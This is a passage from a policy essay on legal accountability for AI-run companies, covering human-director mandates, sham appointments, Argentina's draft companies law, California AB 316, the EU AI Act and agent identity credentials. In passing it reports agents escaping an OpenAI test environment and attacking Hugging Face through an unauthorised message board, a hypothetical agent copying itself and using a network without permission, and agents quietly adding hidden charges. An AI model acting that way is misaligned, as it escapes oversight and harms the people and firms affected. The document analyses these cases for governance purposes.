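A bookkeeper may notice that the payments agent is paying some invoices twice but have no authority over the agent. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The bookkeeper can explain the problem in detail and should reasonably be expected to report it, but punishing them for the lost money would achieve little. Once they email the director about the problem, the director has both the knowledge and the power to act, and can no longer plead ignorance.

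Accountability is harder to assign when one person has the knowledge, another has the responsibility, and each relies on the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both tests, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. The wholesaler would have the same gap if the engineer who set up the contracts agent knew that it misread delivery clauses, while the director who signed for its work believed it was reliable. A law that let a business satisfy the five conditions with five different people would allow this gap.

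A person can also appear to have power without having it. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option". The supervisor's veto would be one too if the agents signed the contract before the supervisor saw it, or if the owner dismissed anyone who used the veto.

### Whether it is fair to punish someone without control

Punishing someone for a harm they could not have prevented seems unfair. The wholesaler's legal representative never saw the contracts agent's misleading promise to a supplier and could not have stopped it. A fine would not make the agent behave better, and it might protect the owner who set up the business this way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that such punishments may be hard to enforce, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Some forms of civil liability require much less. The objection is therefore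 stronger against a prison sentence than against an order to compensate the supplier, especially if the representative is insured.

The usual reply is that the representative voluntarily accepted the post and, with it, a duty to obtain control. Van den Hoven earlier made a similar argument about pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision-avoidance systems. Before a flight, a pilot should check, personally or through others, whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who doesn't check and then can't prevent a collision may be responsible for not having checked. By the same reasoning, the representative should have asked for the logs and the password before signing anything.

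The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Kiener, who distinguishes that opportunity from an earlier one to take precautions. Someone who had the earlier opportunity owes an explanation even if the harm was unforeseeable and they did nothing wrong. They can be blamed only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This makes a good case for questioning the representative, but a weaker one for punishing them. The owner and the developer can still be answerable too, since Baum and colleagues hold that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

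American food law goes further and allows punishment. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops, over rodents in the company's warehouses. Inspectors had written to him about the rodents, and a later inspection found them still there. The Court did not require proof that he had personally done anything to cause the problem. It held that officers with enough authority must seek out and correct violations and take steps to prevent them. To be liable, the president had to have the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, not just the office. According to Casebriefs, he could have escaped liability by showing that he was powerless to do so.

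*Park* therefore supports the reply only for people who have real authority. The defence of powerlessness creates a problem for AI-run businesses, because a legal representative could prepare for it by never asking for the password. A legislature could address this by making it an offence to accept the post without first getting access to the agents' records and a working way to stop them. That would punish a choice the person controlled. But it would be unfair to an employee who had to accept the post or lose their job, so in those cases the duty would have to fall on the owner.

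Sometimes the agents' behaviour is too hard to inspect or correct for anyone to control them. Baum and colleagues conclude that a high-risk system like this should not be used until that changes. A careful candidate would refuse to be accountable for it, and the owner would then have to improve the agents or appoint a less careful person.

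## Why a legal mandate might keep people in charge

Even if some owners would appoint a careless person, a law that requires a human might still do more good than no law. The case for it depends on five premises:

1. Without a mandate, firms that no human directs would gain ground on firms that people direct.
2. A legislature can make a human role a condition of trading.
3. Firms will fill the role, because they need courts, banks and customers.
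4. The person who fills it will direct the firm.
5. Direction by such people keeps firms closer to human interests.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a similar argument in *The Rights Monster*. They warn that machine-only corporations would start a gradual loss of human power, and they recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. They also want courts to be able to read an AI system's decisions, so that nobody can use the system to escape liability. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

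### Whether firms without people would gain ground

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to favour firms that hand control to AI. They add that markets already reward some conduct that harms people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Suppose the wholesaler's pricing agent finds that cafés rarely notice a 2 per cent handling charge. A human clerk might feel awkward about adding it to every order, but an agent told to raise profit could add it to all of them within the hour, and rivals that left it off would earn less.

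*Why do we need social singularity?* calls such unhindered progress highly unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. For example, some cafés might prefer to deal with people, and an insurer might refuse to cover contracts that nobody had read. But passing laws is one of the main ways a society interferes with technology, so the objection supports a mandate if it relies on legislatures stepping in. If customers and insurers would hold the agents back without any law, most firms would keep a human director anyway, and a mandate would add little burden.

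### Making a person the price of trading

Legislatures can clearly require a human, since Delaware already does so for corporate boards. A mandate for AI-run businesses could go further and make a responsible person a condition of using institutions such as courts and banks. A statute could bar an AI-run wholesaler without such a person from suing a café over an unpaid invoice, and forbid banks to open an account for the wholesaler.

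American employers have responded strongly to laws much vaguer than this mandate. The sociologists Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 organisations and found that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later laws on workplace safety and benefits led them to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments to manage compliance. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, a study of 52 organisations, Edelman (1990) found that firms adopted formal protections for employees because the civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment look illegitimate.

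Managers may forget why such offices were created. In Dobbin and Sutton's study, middle managers came to justify the new departments in purely economic terms. The wholesaler might likewise hire a director to satisfy the law and then keep them because they catch bad contracts, or the director might end up spending the whole week on sales. The comparison is weaker because those employers already had personnel managers who stood to gain from bigger departments, while an AI-run business may have nobody inside it who would benefit from a larger human role.

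Firms also differ in how much they need courts, banks and human customers. A seller that takes payment before delivery rarely has to sue anyone. If it accepts digital currency, it may not need a bank, and if its customers are other firms' AI purchasing agents, they may never check who is in charge. So a threat to cut off access to courts, banks and customers would have the least effect on some of the most automated firms.

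A mandate could also drive businesses offshore, since governments compete for company registrations. Even a rule for everyone who sells in a state would be hard to enforce against a foreign firm that sells accounting software over the internet. The firms that left would probably be those with the fewest people, so the proportion of local firms under human direction would rise, but the firms that left would still operate elsewhere. This matters more for a safety rule than for many other regulations, because a foreign firm without human direction can still take customers from human-directed firms at home. The objection is strongest against a small state acting alone. A market as large as the United States or the European Union could impose the rule with less risk, because few sellers could do without its customers.

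### Whether the person would direct the firm

The person who takes the job of accountable human might direct the firm out of professional pride or fear of prosecution. But the owner chooses that person, and some directors cost far more than others.

Suppose the cup wholesaler makes $600,000 a year in profit before paying a director. A director with real duties costs $200,000 a year, while one hired only to sign whatever arrives costs $5,000.

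Suppose the only penalty for having no human at all is a $1 million fine, and the owner has a 5 per cent chance of paying it in any year. The expected cost is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000 a year, which is $150,000 less than employing a real director. A larger fine might not help, because a company with little money in its account could not pay it.

Now suppose the authorities have a 50 per cent chance of catching the firm, and bar it from trading for a year if they do. The expected cost of having no human rises to 0.5 × $600,000, or $300,000. Paying $200,000 for a real director is now cheaper for the owner than having nobody.

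The owner could also hire the name, however. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities expose an empty appointment during the year and exclude the firm for it. The hired name then has an expected cost of $5,000 + $600,000*p*. The real director is cheaper only if:

$200,000 < $5,000 + $600,000*p*

*p* > 195,000 / 600,000 = 0.325

Every year, the authorities would have to expose about one in three empty appointments, in which a firm hires someone only to lend their name. That would be hard because exposing one takes an inspection, whereas a registrar's computer can find a blank field in seconds. The authorities might, for example, catch 95 per cent of firms that name nobody but only 5 per cent of those with a hired name.

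| Owner's choice | Chance of exclusion in a year | Expected yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name nobody | 95% | $570,000 |
| Hire a name | 5% | $35,000 |
| Employ a real director | None | $200,000 |

Stricter checks for missing names would make naming nobody more expensive, but hiring someone just to lend their name would still be $165,000 cheaper than employing a real director. A strict but weakly checked duty to name someone therefore favors firms that comply only on paper. The competition that makes a mandate seem necessary would reward these firms, because a wholesaler with a real director has to earn that $165,000 back from its cafés, while a rival without one can spend it on lower prices.

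The 32.5 per cent threshold depends on the assumptions. It would fall to 20 per cent if the real director prevented $75,000 of bad orders a year, or if the risk of personal punishment led hired names to charge $80,000 instead of $5,000. It would rise to 42.5 per cent if careful review lost the firm $60,000 in orders. A firm that could reopen under another name after three months would lose only about $150,000 from exclusion, so a real director would not be worth the money even if exposure were certain. A wholesaler with a yearly profit of $150,000 could not afford the director, which suggests that a mandate should exempt small firms or let them share one.

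The same calculation applies to moving offshore. The owner would save $200,000 by leaving, so the move would leave the owner better off if it cost the firm less than a third of its profit.

Real owners do not know *p*, and advisers may exaggerate it. *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (Edelman, 2004) describes earlier research on lawsuits by employees who claimed that their dismissal breached an implied contract. Management journals repeatedly put the typical jury award at half a million dollars, but the median was $93,750 in California and $100,000 in Michigan, the two states most sympathetic to such claims. Similar exaggeration might frighten some owners into hiring a real director even where inspections are rare. It might also create a market for cheap certificates sold as protection.

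### How employers answered civil rights law

The best-known evidence that firms meet legal demands with visible structures is the sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 study, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. The study used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 between 1964 and 1989. The Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination.

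Employers wrote internal rules that looked like statutes, opened offices that looked like government agencies and set up grievance procedures that looked like courts. According to Edelman, few employers created grievance procedures for discrimination in the first years after the act, but the number rose sharply in the mid-1970s. Some early adopters designed these structures to gain legitimacy. Later firms often copied them because they seemed natural and proper, and people came to treat them as proof of compliance, although the statute didn't require them.

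Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) concludes from the study that firms are likely to decide for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, when it dictates their procedures and when it is weakly enforced. A duty to keep "meaningful human oversight" of AI agents would meet all three conditions if it came without a definition or inspectors. A duty to name a director is much clearer, but it establishes only that the firm must have a director.

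The 1992 study shows how the structures spread, but not whether they worked. Edelman and Stephen Petterson tested that in 1999 with a national sample of organisations from 1984 to 1989. Neither equal opportunity offices nor affirmative action plans significantly improved the representation of women or minorities, and the plans had a negative effect for women. But organisations with equal opportunity offices were more likely to start recruitment programmes, which were associated with more minority employees. Edelman cautions that the results might have been different in an earlier period, because there was little enthusiasm for civil rights in the late 1980s. A named director might similarly achieve little alone but still help by pressing the owner to buy better monitoring.

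In later work, Edelman argues that firms' responses also change the law. Under the theory of legal endogeneity, law gets much of its meaning from the organisations it regulates. Lawyers and personnel managers devise a way to comply, other firms copy it, and judges eventually accept it as what the law requires. Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, describes how this happened with grievance procedures. Judges at first occasionally mentioned them in decisions, then began treating them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in some harassment cases.

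*When organizations rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, tested the theory on a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the act. As these structures became more common, judges increasingly inferred from them that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structures worked. Judges were especially likely to do this when they had to assess an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. It is similarly hard to observe whether a director really directs a firm, so a judge might be tempted to rely on a signed quarterly review.

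This deference seems to affect who wins. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures uncritically. The effect was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a firm with good procedures may also discriminate less. But the finding is still a problem for the wholesaler's inspector, who can expose an empty appointment only if the courts have a standard for calling it empty. If judges came to accept a quarterly signature as direction, *p* would fall towards zero even if the statute and the number of inspections stayed the same.

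A legislature could make symbolic compliance less likely by writing a more exact law. In a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), Kimberly Krawiec identifies ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures and legal intermediaries as causes of such compliance. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that structures with tangible goals, such as timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities, put more of them in management when employers had to answer for meeting the goals. There is no equally obvious way to measure human direction. A statute could require a director to overrule the agents a certain number of times a month, but the owner could meet the target by having the director overrule them on trivial matters. A practical test, such as halting the purchasing agent in front of an inspector, would be harder to fake, though it would prove only that the director could intervene.

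### Whether human direction would serve people

A director who really does direct the firm might leave people better off. One reason for hope is that, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, even badly misaligned societies of the past relied on people. That reliance gave people some influence, and those societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A director also lives among the people the firm affects, and can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison.

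A human in charge may also make it harder for a company to distance itself from its machines. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) argue that people must answer for the machines they build, and describe companies that resist doing so. When the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed a software change that it described as separate from the model, and the apology appeared under the chatbot's name. Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a wrongful-death suit over its chatbot, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability law did not apply to a service. The judge accepted neither argument, which suggests that courts can sometimes hold companies responsible without a new mandate. Both companies also had human executives and still tried to avoid responsibility.

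Human directors have run many harmful firms, and a director whose bonus depends on profit might welcome the hidden handling charge. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also about reliance on very large numbers of people, whereas a mandate would give each firm only one director. That director could not replace the wages, strikes and everyday refusals of a whole workforce, so even perfect compliance would restore only a small part of the human influence they expect AI to erode.

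Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems some legal rights would make people safer. Using game theory, they conclude that current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They would give AI systems basic private law rights like those of companies, including the right to make contracts. An AI system that could trade and own property would presumably have more to gain from peace. Hoel and Aguirre, however, expect almost any such rights to lead towards human disempowerment.

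Salib and Goldstein's model concerns AI systems that have their own aims and enough power to fight for them. The wholesaler's agents own nothing and work for the owner's profit, so a human director would take nothing away from them. If future agents had their own aims, a mandate could block the bargain that Salib and Goldstein propose, because an AI system could not trade without a human's permission.

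## Laws and proposals that require a named responsible person

Hoel and Aguirre make the most direct proposal for such a mandate in *The Rights Monster*, released on 2 December 2026, which calls for "natural-person control over AI systems". Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, explains that each company would need at least one identifiable human who really controls it and answers for its conduct. The rule would cover companies that only trade in a jurisdiction as well as those formed there, so the cup wholesaler could not escape it by registering in Wyoming.

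### The case for a human in every company

Hoel and Aguirre call a company that software runs a machine corporation, or M-corp. They mainly object that a court has nobody to imprison when an M-corp breaks the law. The worst it faces is a fine or dissolution, so it can treat the law as a cost. Suppose the wholesaler's agents could earn an extra $400,000 by describing ordinary cups as compostable, with a 10 per cent chance of a $2 million fine. The expected fine is $200,000, which leaves an expected gain of $200,000 from lying. A human director facing the same potential gain and fine would also risk prison, and might well refuse.

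The argument is strongest where nobody told the agents to lie, since an owner who tells them to can already go to prison. It also depends on directors of ordinary firms facing a real risk of prison. But outside fields such as food law, a prosecutor usually has to prove what a director knew or intended, and a director who stayed away from the agents' work would be hard to convict.

The company's own guilt would also be hard to prove, because it depends on what its employees intended. An M-corp has no employees, so the evidence would be in the agents' reasoning logs, which Markovic reports could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. The requirement to name a responsible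 human depends on readable records, because without them that person would have little to tell a court.

*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) argues that an AI system running a company inherits the company's rights. Companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over several centuries, and in the United States they can spend money to influence elections. Hoel argues that such AI systems would then press for more rights, and that they can plead their own case in a way that a company cannot. Hoel thinks Delaware's draft could start this process in 2027. Legally, the rights belong to the company, and an AI system running it would not acquire them any more than a human chief executive does. The worry still makes sense in practice if no owner or director decides how the company uses its rights.

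*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that a government could dissolve an AI-run company that caused trouble, which is a reason to be less alarmed. States create the rights of corporations and can take them away, whereas they merely recognise the basic rights of human beings. The legal point is sound, but it is a safeguard only if governments act in time and the software does not restart inside a new company, though Hoel and Aguirre expect that it would.

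Of the five conditions for accountability, the proposal directly covers identification, sanction and power. It places all three in one person, so a business cannot give control to one human and liability to another. Knowledge and explanation would have to come from the readable records. The proposal's effect depends largely on what counts as real control. The wholesaler's owner looks at the bank balance once a month but could shut the agents down on any evening. If a court accepted that as real control, the owner would already comply and nothing would change. If control had to include regular review, the law would have to define review, and inspectors would have to check that it happened.

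Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The second problem seems more serious, because paying someone to lend their name costs much less than hiring a real director. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that banks could help if the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, updated its rules to exclude M-corps. But a bank would find it as hard as a registrar does to tell who runs the company.

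### Argentina's draft and the people it still needs

Argentina's government wants to make companies without staff easier to form. According to the newspaper El Cronista, existing law does not provide for a company without people, and a company's members must be humans or legal persons that humans represent. In May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law. President Javier Milei promoted "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June, Brakel reports. The bill, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), uses different names for the two relevant forms, the automated company and the DAO.

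Under article 14, a company of any type counts as automated if it operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its agents cause. An Argentine cup wholesaler that outsourced its warehouse could probably qualify by changing its articles and name. Cafés would then know from the name that they were dealing with software. But if a mistake by the AI agent handling its contracts cost a café more than the company owned, article 14 would give the café no claim against the owner.

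Article 14 does not mention a responsible human. The requirements that involve people are in the general rules. Every company needs at least one member, although that member can be another company. The directors of a share company must give an address in Argentina where courts can serve papers on them, and the address stays valid for five years after they leave. Directors also remain fully responsible when they delegate executive work to managers.

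The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites a legal analysis that found a "human floor" in the draft, because directors still have to answer for the AI systems they set up or oversee. The floor is lower in the simplified share company, a more flexible form whose articles may limit or waive some of the duties administrators owe the company. An owner who wanted an undemanding director could choose this form.

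The draft's DAO goes further because it may run wholly or partly by itself under a protocol, the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. A company that uses such technology only for its records does not qualify. The Next Web points out that even this form needs a human legal representative, a promoter who has unlimited liability for obligations at formation, and a compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Under the draft, each of them has a smaller role than the title suggests.

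The legal representative must be a human being, and the DAO must enter the appointment in the public register. The representative binds the company in acts that require human intervention, but article 260 does not list those acts. If the wholesaler were a DAO and its purchasing agent ordered 40,000 cups by mistake, the representative would probably have no part in the order. They would be liable only for harm they caused intentionally, by abusing their powers, or by breaching the law, the articles or the instructions of the company's competent body. In a DAO, those instructions could come from the protocol, so a representative who refused to sign a foolish but lawful contract might run a greater legal risk than one who signed it.

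The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and sets the company up. Their unlimited liability covers only the obligations they take on to form and register it, and registration releases them. The Next Web reports that critics fear this liability may be inadequate once the company makes decisions that nobody fully understands. Under the draft, the liability would normally end before the company made its first sale as a registered DAO. The article describes the promoter as human, but the draft uses only the word "person", so another company might be able to fill the role.

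A DAO needs a compliance officer only if it must register with the Financial Information Unit, Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency. One of the legal representatives then takes the post, so a DAO with a company as its promoter could meet all three requirements with one human. The table shows whether each role meets the five conditions.

| Role in a DAO | Identification | Explanation | Sanction | Knowledge | Power |
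| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal representative | Yes, in the public register | Can be asked, but may have little to tell | Only for intent, abuse of powers or a breach of rules or instructions | No stated duty to follow the agents' decisions | Acts that need a human |
| Promoter | Yes, in the founding document | About how the company began | Unlimited for formation debts until registration | Of the original set-up | None required after registration |
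| Compliance officer | Yes, to the financial authority | About suspicious money | As a representative, plus any penalties in money-laundering law | Of payments, if the systems show them | Depends on access to the agents |

Officials would have few ways to check whether these people do anything. The registry must register a simplified share company within 24 hours of receiving its articles if the formal requirements are met, and article 2 forbids registries from adding their own conditions. A DAO's digital records must allow someone to reconstruct later what the company owned and owed. Those records would show the 40,000 cups but not necessarily why the agent ordered them. Inspectors would also need a court order to examine any part of the protocol protected as intellectual property or a trade secret.

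Other articles impose liability based on what people do, whatever their title. The draft bans hidden members and people who lend their names, and makes them liable without limit if the company cannot pay. This ban is among the rules on members, so it probably would not cover a hired legal representative. Article 3 is broader. If someone uses a company to break the law or defeat the rights of others, a court can extend liability to its members or controllers without proof of fraudulent intent. A controller can be anyone with a dominant influence over the company. An owner who set up the automated wholesaler to cheat suppliers could not avoid liability by appointing a representative, although the draft also directs courts to apply this exception sparingly. Article 3 would be less useful to a supplier who lost money through an agent's honest mistake.

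According to the legal news site Diario Judicial (2026), the hardest question is how to attribute will, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators. The draft addresses responsibility through the company's assets, but it gives courts much less guidance on whose will to examine when a rule depends on intent.

### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

The sharpest public criticism came from outside Argentina. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city that the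 Dutch built at Jayakarta. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

Milei replied on social media that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate. According to The Next Web's summary of his reasoning, regulators would deal with a named structure rather than software that now operates in the shadows of existing law.

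Milei has a point about visibility. Under existing American law, a company that defers to its agents looks like any other. An Argentine supplier would see the word "Automatizada" on the invoice and could ask for payment in advance. The label helps less once something has gone wrong and the supplier wants someone to explain or pay for the order. Owners who dislike the label may also leave it off and keep an employee or two.

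The Dutch East India Company, Harari's example, had human directors and governors throughout. It is therefore better evidence that identifiable people can do great harm through a company than that companies need identifiable people. Suleyman's objection is mostly about the standing of the agents themselves, but in the draft the company is the legal person and the agents remain its tools. This distinction may not reassure anyone who shares Hoel's view that software in control of a company gets the use of the company's rights.

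*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) states Harari's concern more precisely, warning that legal personality for AI systems could let human actors hide behind "synthetic fronts". Courts can sometimes look through a company to the people who abused it, but adding another artificial person would make those people harder to reach. An automated company poses less of this problem than an AI system with full legal personality, because the company's owners and directors are still on file. The warning applies most clearly to a DAO whose only active human is a representative who follows instructions.

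According to The Next Web, Congress had not yet decided on the bill in early July 2026, and in December Markovic still described Milei's non-human corporation as a proposal. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would modernise the existing companies law and also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and its summary mentions identifying real owners and safeguards for third parties. Argentina could therefore adopt the new company forms together with stricter rules about the people behind them.

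### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm involving AI. Markovic explains that a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm on its own. The law does not require anyone to be named as responsible in advance.

Suppose the wholesaler's contracts agent assures a café in Sacramento that the wholesaler's cups are safe for boiling soup, and a customer is burned when one splits. The customer sues the wholesaler and the firm that built the agent. Neither firm can defend itself by saying that the agent made up the assurance on its own. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the assurance led the café to use the cups for soup. The two firms can still dispute the facts or blame each other.

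Air Canada tried a similar defence over its chatbot in 2024 and lost, so AB 316 may partly confirm what courts would have decided anyway. It also leaves AI companies with other defences. Stanger and Schneier describe how OpenAI responded when the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide sued it. The company pleaded that the claims would restrain protected speech, that it offers ChatGPT "as is", and that the boy had got round its safeguards. AB 316 would not bar these arguments, because none of them depends on ChatGPT having acted by itself.

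The Californian approach has a clear advantage over a duty to name someone, because it covers defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, whatever titles the company has assigned. If the wholesaler paid a stranger $5,000 to be its responsible human, the payment would not help its defence. The state needs no inspectors to decide whether the stranger really directs the business, and small firms have no form to file. Firms that expect to lose such suits also have a reason to supervise their AI agents before any harm occurs.

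But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the injured person has to find a defendant who can pay, often a company. Blycha and colleagues explain that because an AI system cannot be jailed, the law currently traces its acts to a legal person, and through that legal person to human beings. AB 316 strengthens the link between the AI system and the company by stopping the company from disowning its agents, but it does not supply the link from the company to a human. If the wholesaler consisted of two LLCs that owned each other, the burned customer could win the case and still find no human behind either of them.

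A duty to name a responsible person in advance is meant to ensure that a business run by AI has a human who can be sent to court. It also gives customers, and regulators who act before anyone is hurt, somebody to question. The duty does not by itself make that person liable for harm the business causes. A legislature would have to decide separately whether they pay for every harm, only for harm caused by their own negligence, or for nothing. The duty could work together with a rule that stops the company from blaming its AI agents.

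Federal policy has meanwhile made the people behind American companies harder to find. The Treasury's interim exemption from ownership reporting became permanent in September 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). An injured customer therefore cannot count on there being a federal record of the wholesaler's owners, even if the police or a court were willing to look for one.

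### Humans assigned to particular work

Some laws require human oversight only for particular uses of AI, not for the whole business. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and must support them. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

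The Act's overseer is almost the reverse of Argentina's legal representative. The Act requires the overseer to have knowledge and power, the two conditions that a company register can hardly check. It does not put the overseer's name on a public register, and the penalties for breaking the duty fall on the organisation. An overseer who neglected the work might lose their job, but a supplier or customer might never learn who they were.

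The duty would also not cover most of what an AI-run wholesaler does, because buying cups and setting their prices are not high-risk uses. It would cover some hiring decisions, since hiring is a high-risk use. Mona, the agent that manages the café in Stockholm, advertised for staff. If it also ranked the applicants, the café would need a competent person to oversee the ranking once the duty applied, but not the order for 3,000 rubber gloves. This limit keeps the burden small and focuses oversight on decisions that can seriously harm people. It also means that a firm could comply fully while no human directed its business as a whole.

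India has two older rules that are stricter about what the human must do. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), the Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a vehicle to stay under its driver's "effective control" at all times. Legal commentators read this as ruling out fully driverless cars, since no Indian statute assigns liability to software when there is no driver. In accounting, AI may draft the figures, but only a human chartered accountant can certify a company's financial statements, and the penalties for a wrong certificate are severe.

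Each rule links the human to something that others can observe. A police officer can see whether anyone is in the driver's seat, and a bank can see whose signature is on the accounts. Neither observation proves that the person is paying attention, but both are easier to establish than whether someone directs a company. The driving rule achieves this by prohibiting driverless cars. An equivalent rule for the wholesaler would require a human at the screen whenever the agents were trading, which would remove much of the reason for having agents.

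A less burdensome model, based on the accounting rule, is a statute that requires a competent human's signature for a few listed acts. For the wholesaler, these might include signing a lease, dismissing a worker and borrowing more than it could repay from a month's sales. Argentina's drafters could add the list to article 260, since their draft already provides for a representative who could sign. They would also have to let the representative refuse, because under the present wording a refusal might count as disobeying instructions.

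## Registering AI agents and tying each one to a person

A rule that a human must sign leases and large loans would not cover most of what the wholesaler's agents do. They send orders, quotes and payments all day to firms that have never dealt with the owner, and a supplier that receives an order from software may not know whose it is. If each agent had a registered identity tied to a person or company, the supplier could find out.

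### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties every action of an AI system to a human principal. Thick identity tells one AI actor from another by picking out units that persist over time and have a coherent set of goals.

When the wholesaler's purchasing agent orders cups, the supplier can use thin identity to find the owner. Thick identity would determine whether the agent that placed the order on Monday is still the same agent on Friday, after its developer has replaced the underlying model and the owner has split it into two copies.

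Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to find out who is behind an account. Thin identity requires some ability to tell agents apart, since otherwise the supplier might bill the wholesaler for a rival's order. But the supplier doesn't need to know whether the wholesaler runs one purchasing agent or fifty, as long as it can trace each order to the right owner.

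Their main example is set in 2030, when someone taps "Yes" to an offer to speed up their home internet. An agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' agents, and routes traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, the FBI knocks on the person's door. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

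The story is invented, but something similar happened in July 2026. AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that the research group METR found more than 1,200 agents coordinating through an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which carried out the attack. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, so they had a company to question. It is a problem of thick identity to work out which agents started the attack and which only passed on a message.

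Arbel and colleagues argue that the law also needs thick identity, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. A competent agent would avoid conduct that brought a penalty harmful to its own goals, but only if the penalty reached the right agent. They would create both kinds of identity through an algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Their argument depends on agents having goals stable enough for a penalty to influence. The wholesaler's purchasing agent may not have such goals, and its owner could quickly replace it. A law that requires an accountable human depends much more on thin identity than on thick identity.

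### From labels to delegated authority

Early proposals focused on labelling. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and others suggested giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information for anyone who deals with that instance. An investigator could then find out whom to question after an accident. Arbel and colleagues say this approach could solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

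A supplier cannot learn from a label what the agent may buy. In 2025 Tobin South and others proposed a framework for "authenticated delegation" that adds this information. It extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, so that a user can give an agent a credential that records whom it acts for and what it may do.

Much of the technology now exists. Blycha and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents from different companies exchange messages. Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID, a service that manages agents' identities within an organisation. According to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), existing and proposed standards can also be used to delegate narrow, revocable authority to an agent and to prove that a user intended a payment.

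### One order for cups

Designs for such a system differ, but an order might work as follows. The purchasing agent is trying to buy 4,000 paper cups for $400 from a manufacturer it has never used.

1. A registry verifies the wholesaler. The owner shows the company's registration papers and a passport, and the registry records both.
2. The registry issues a credential to the agent. This is a short digital file that names the wholesaler as principal and lets the agent buy packaging, for up to $1,000 an order, until the end of the year. The registry signs the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one digit of the limit.
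3. The agent sends its order with the credential. It signs the order with a secret key of its own, so that someone who has merely copied the credential cannot use it.
4. The manufacturer's software checks both signatures, compares the order with the agent's limits, and looks for the credential on a list of revoked ones.
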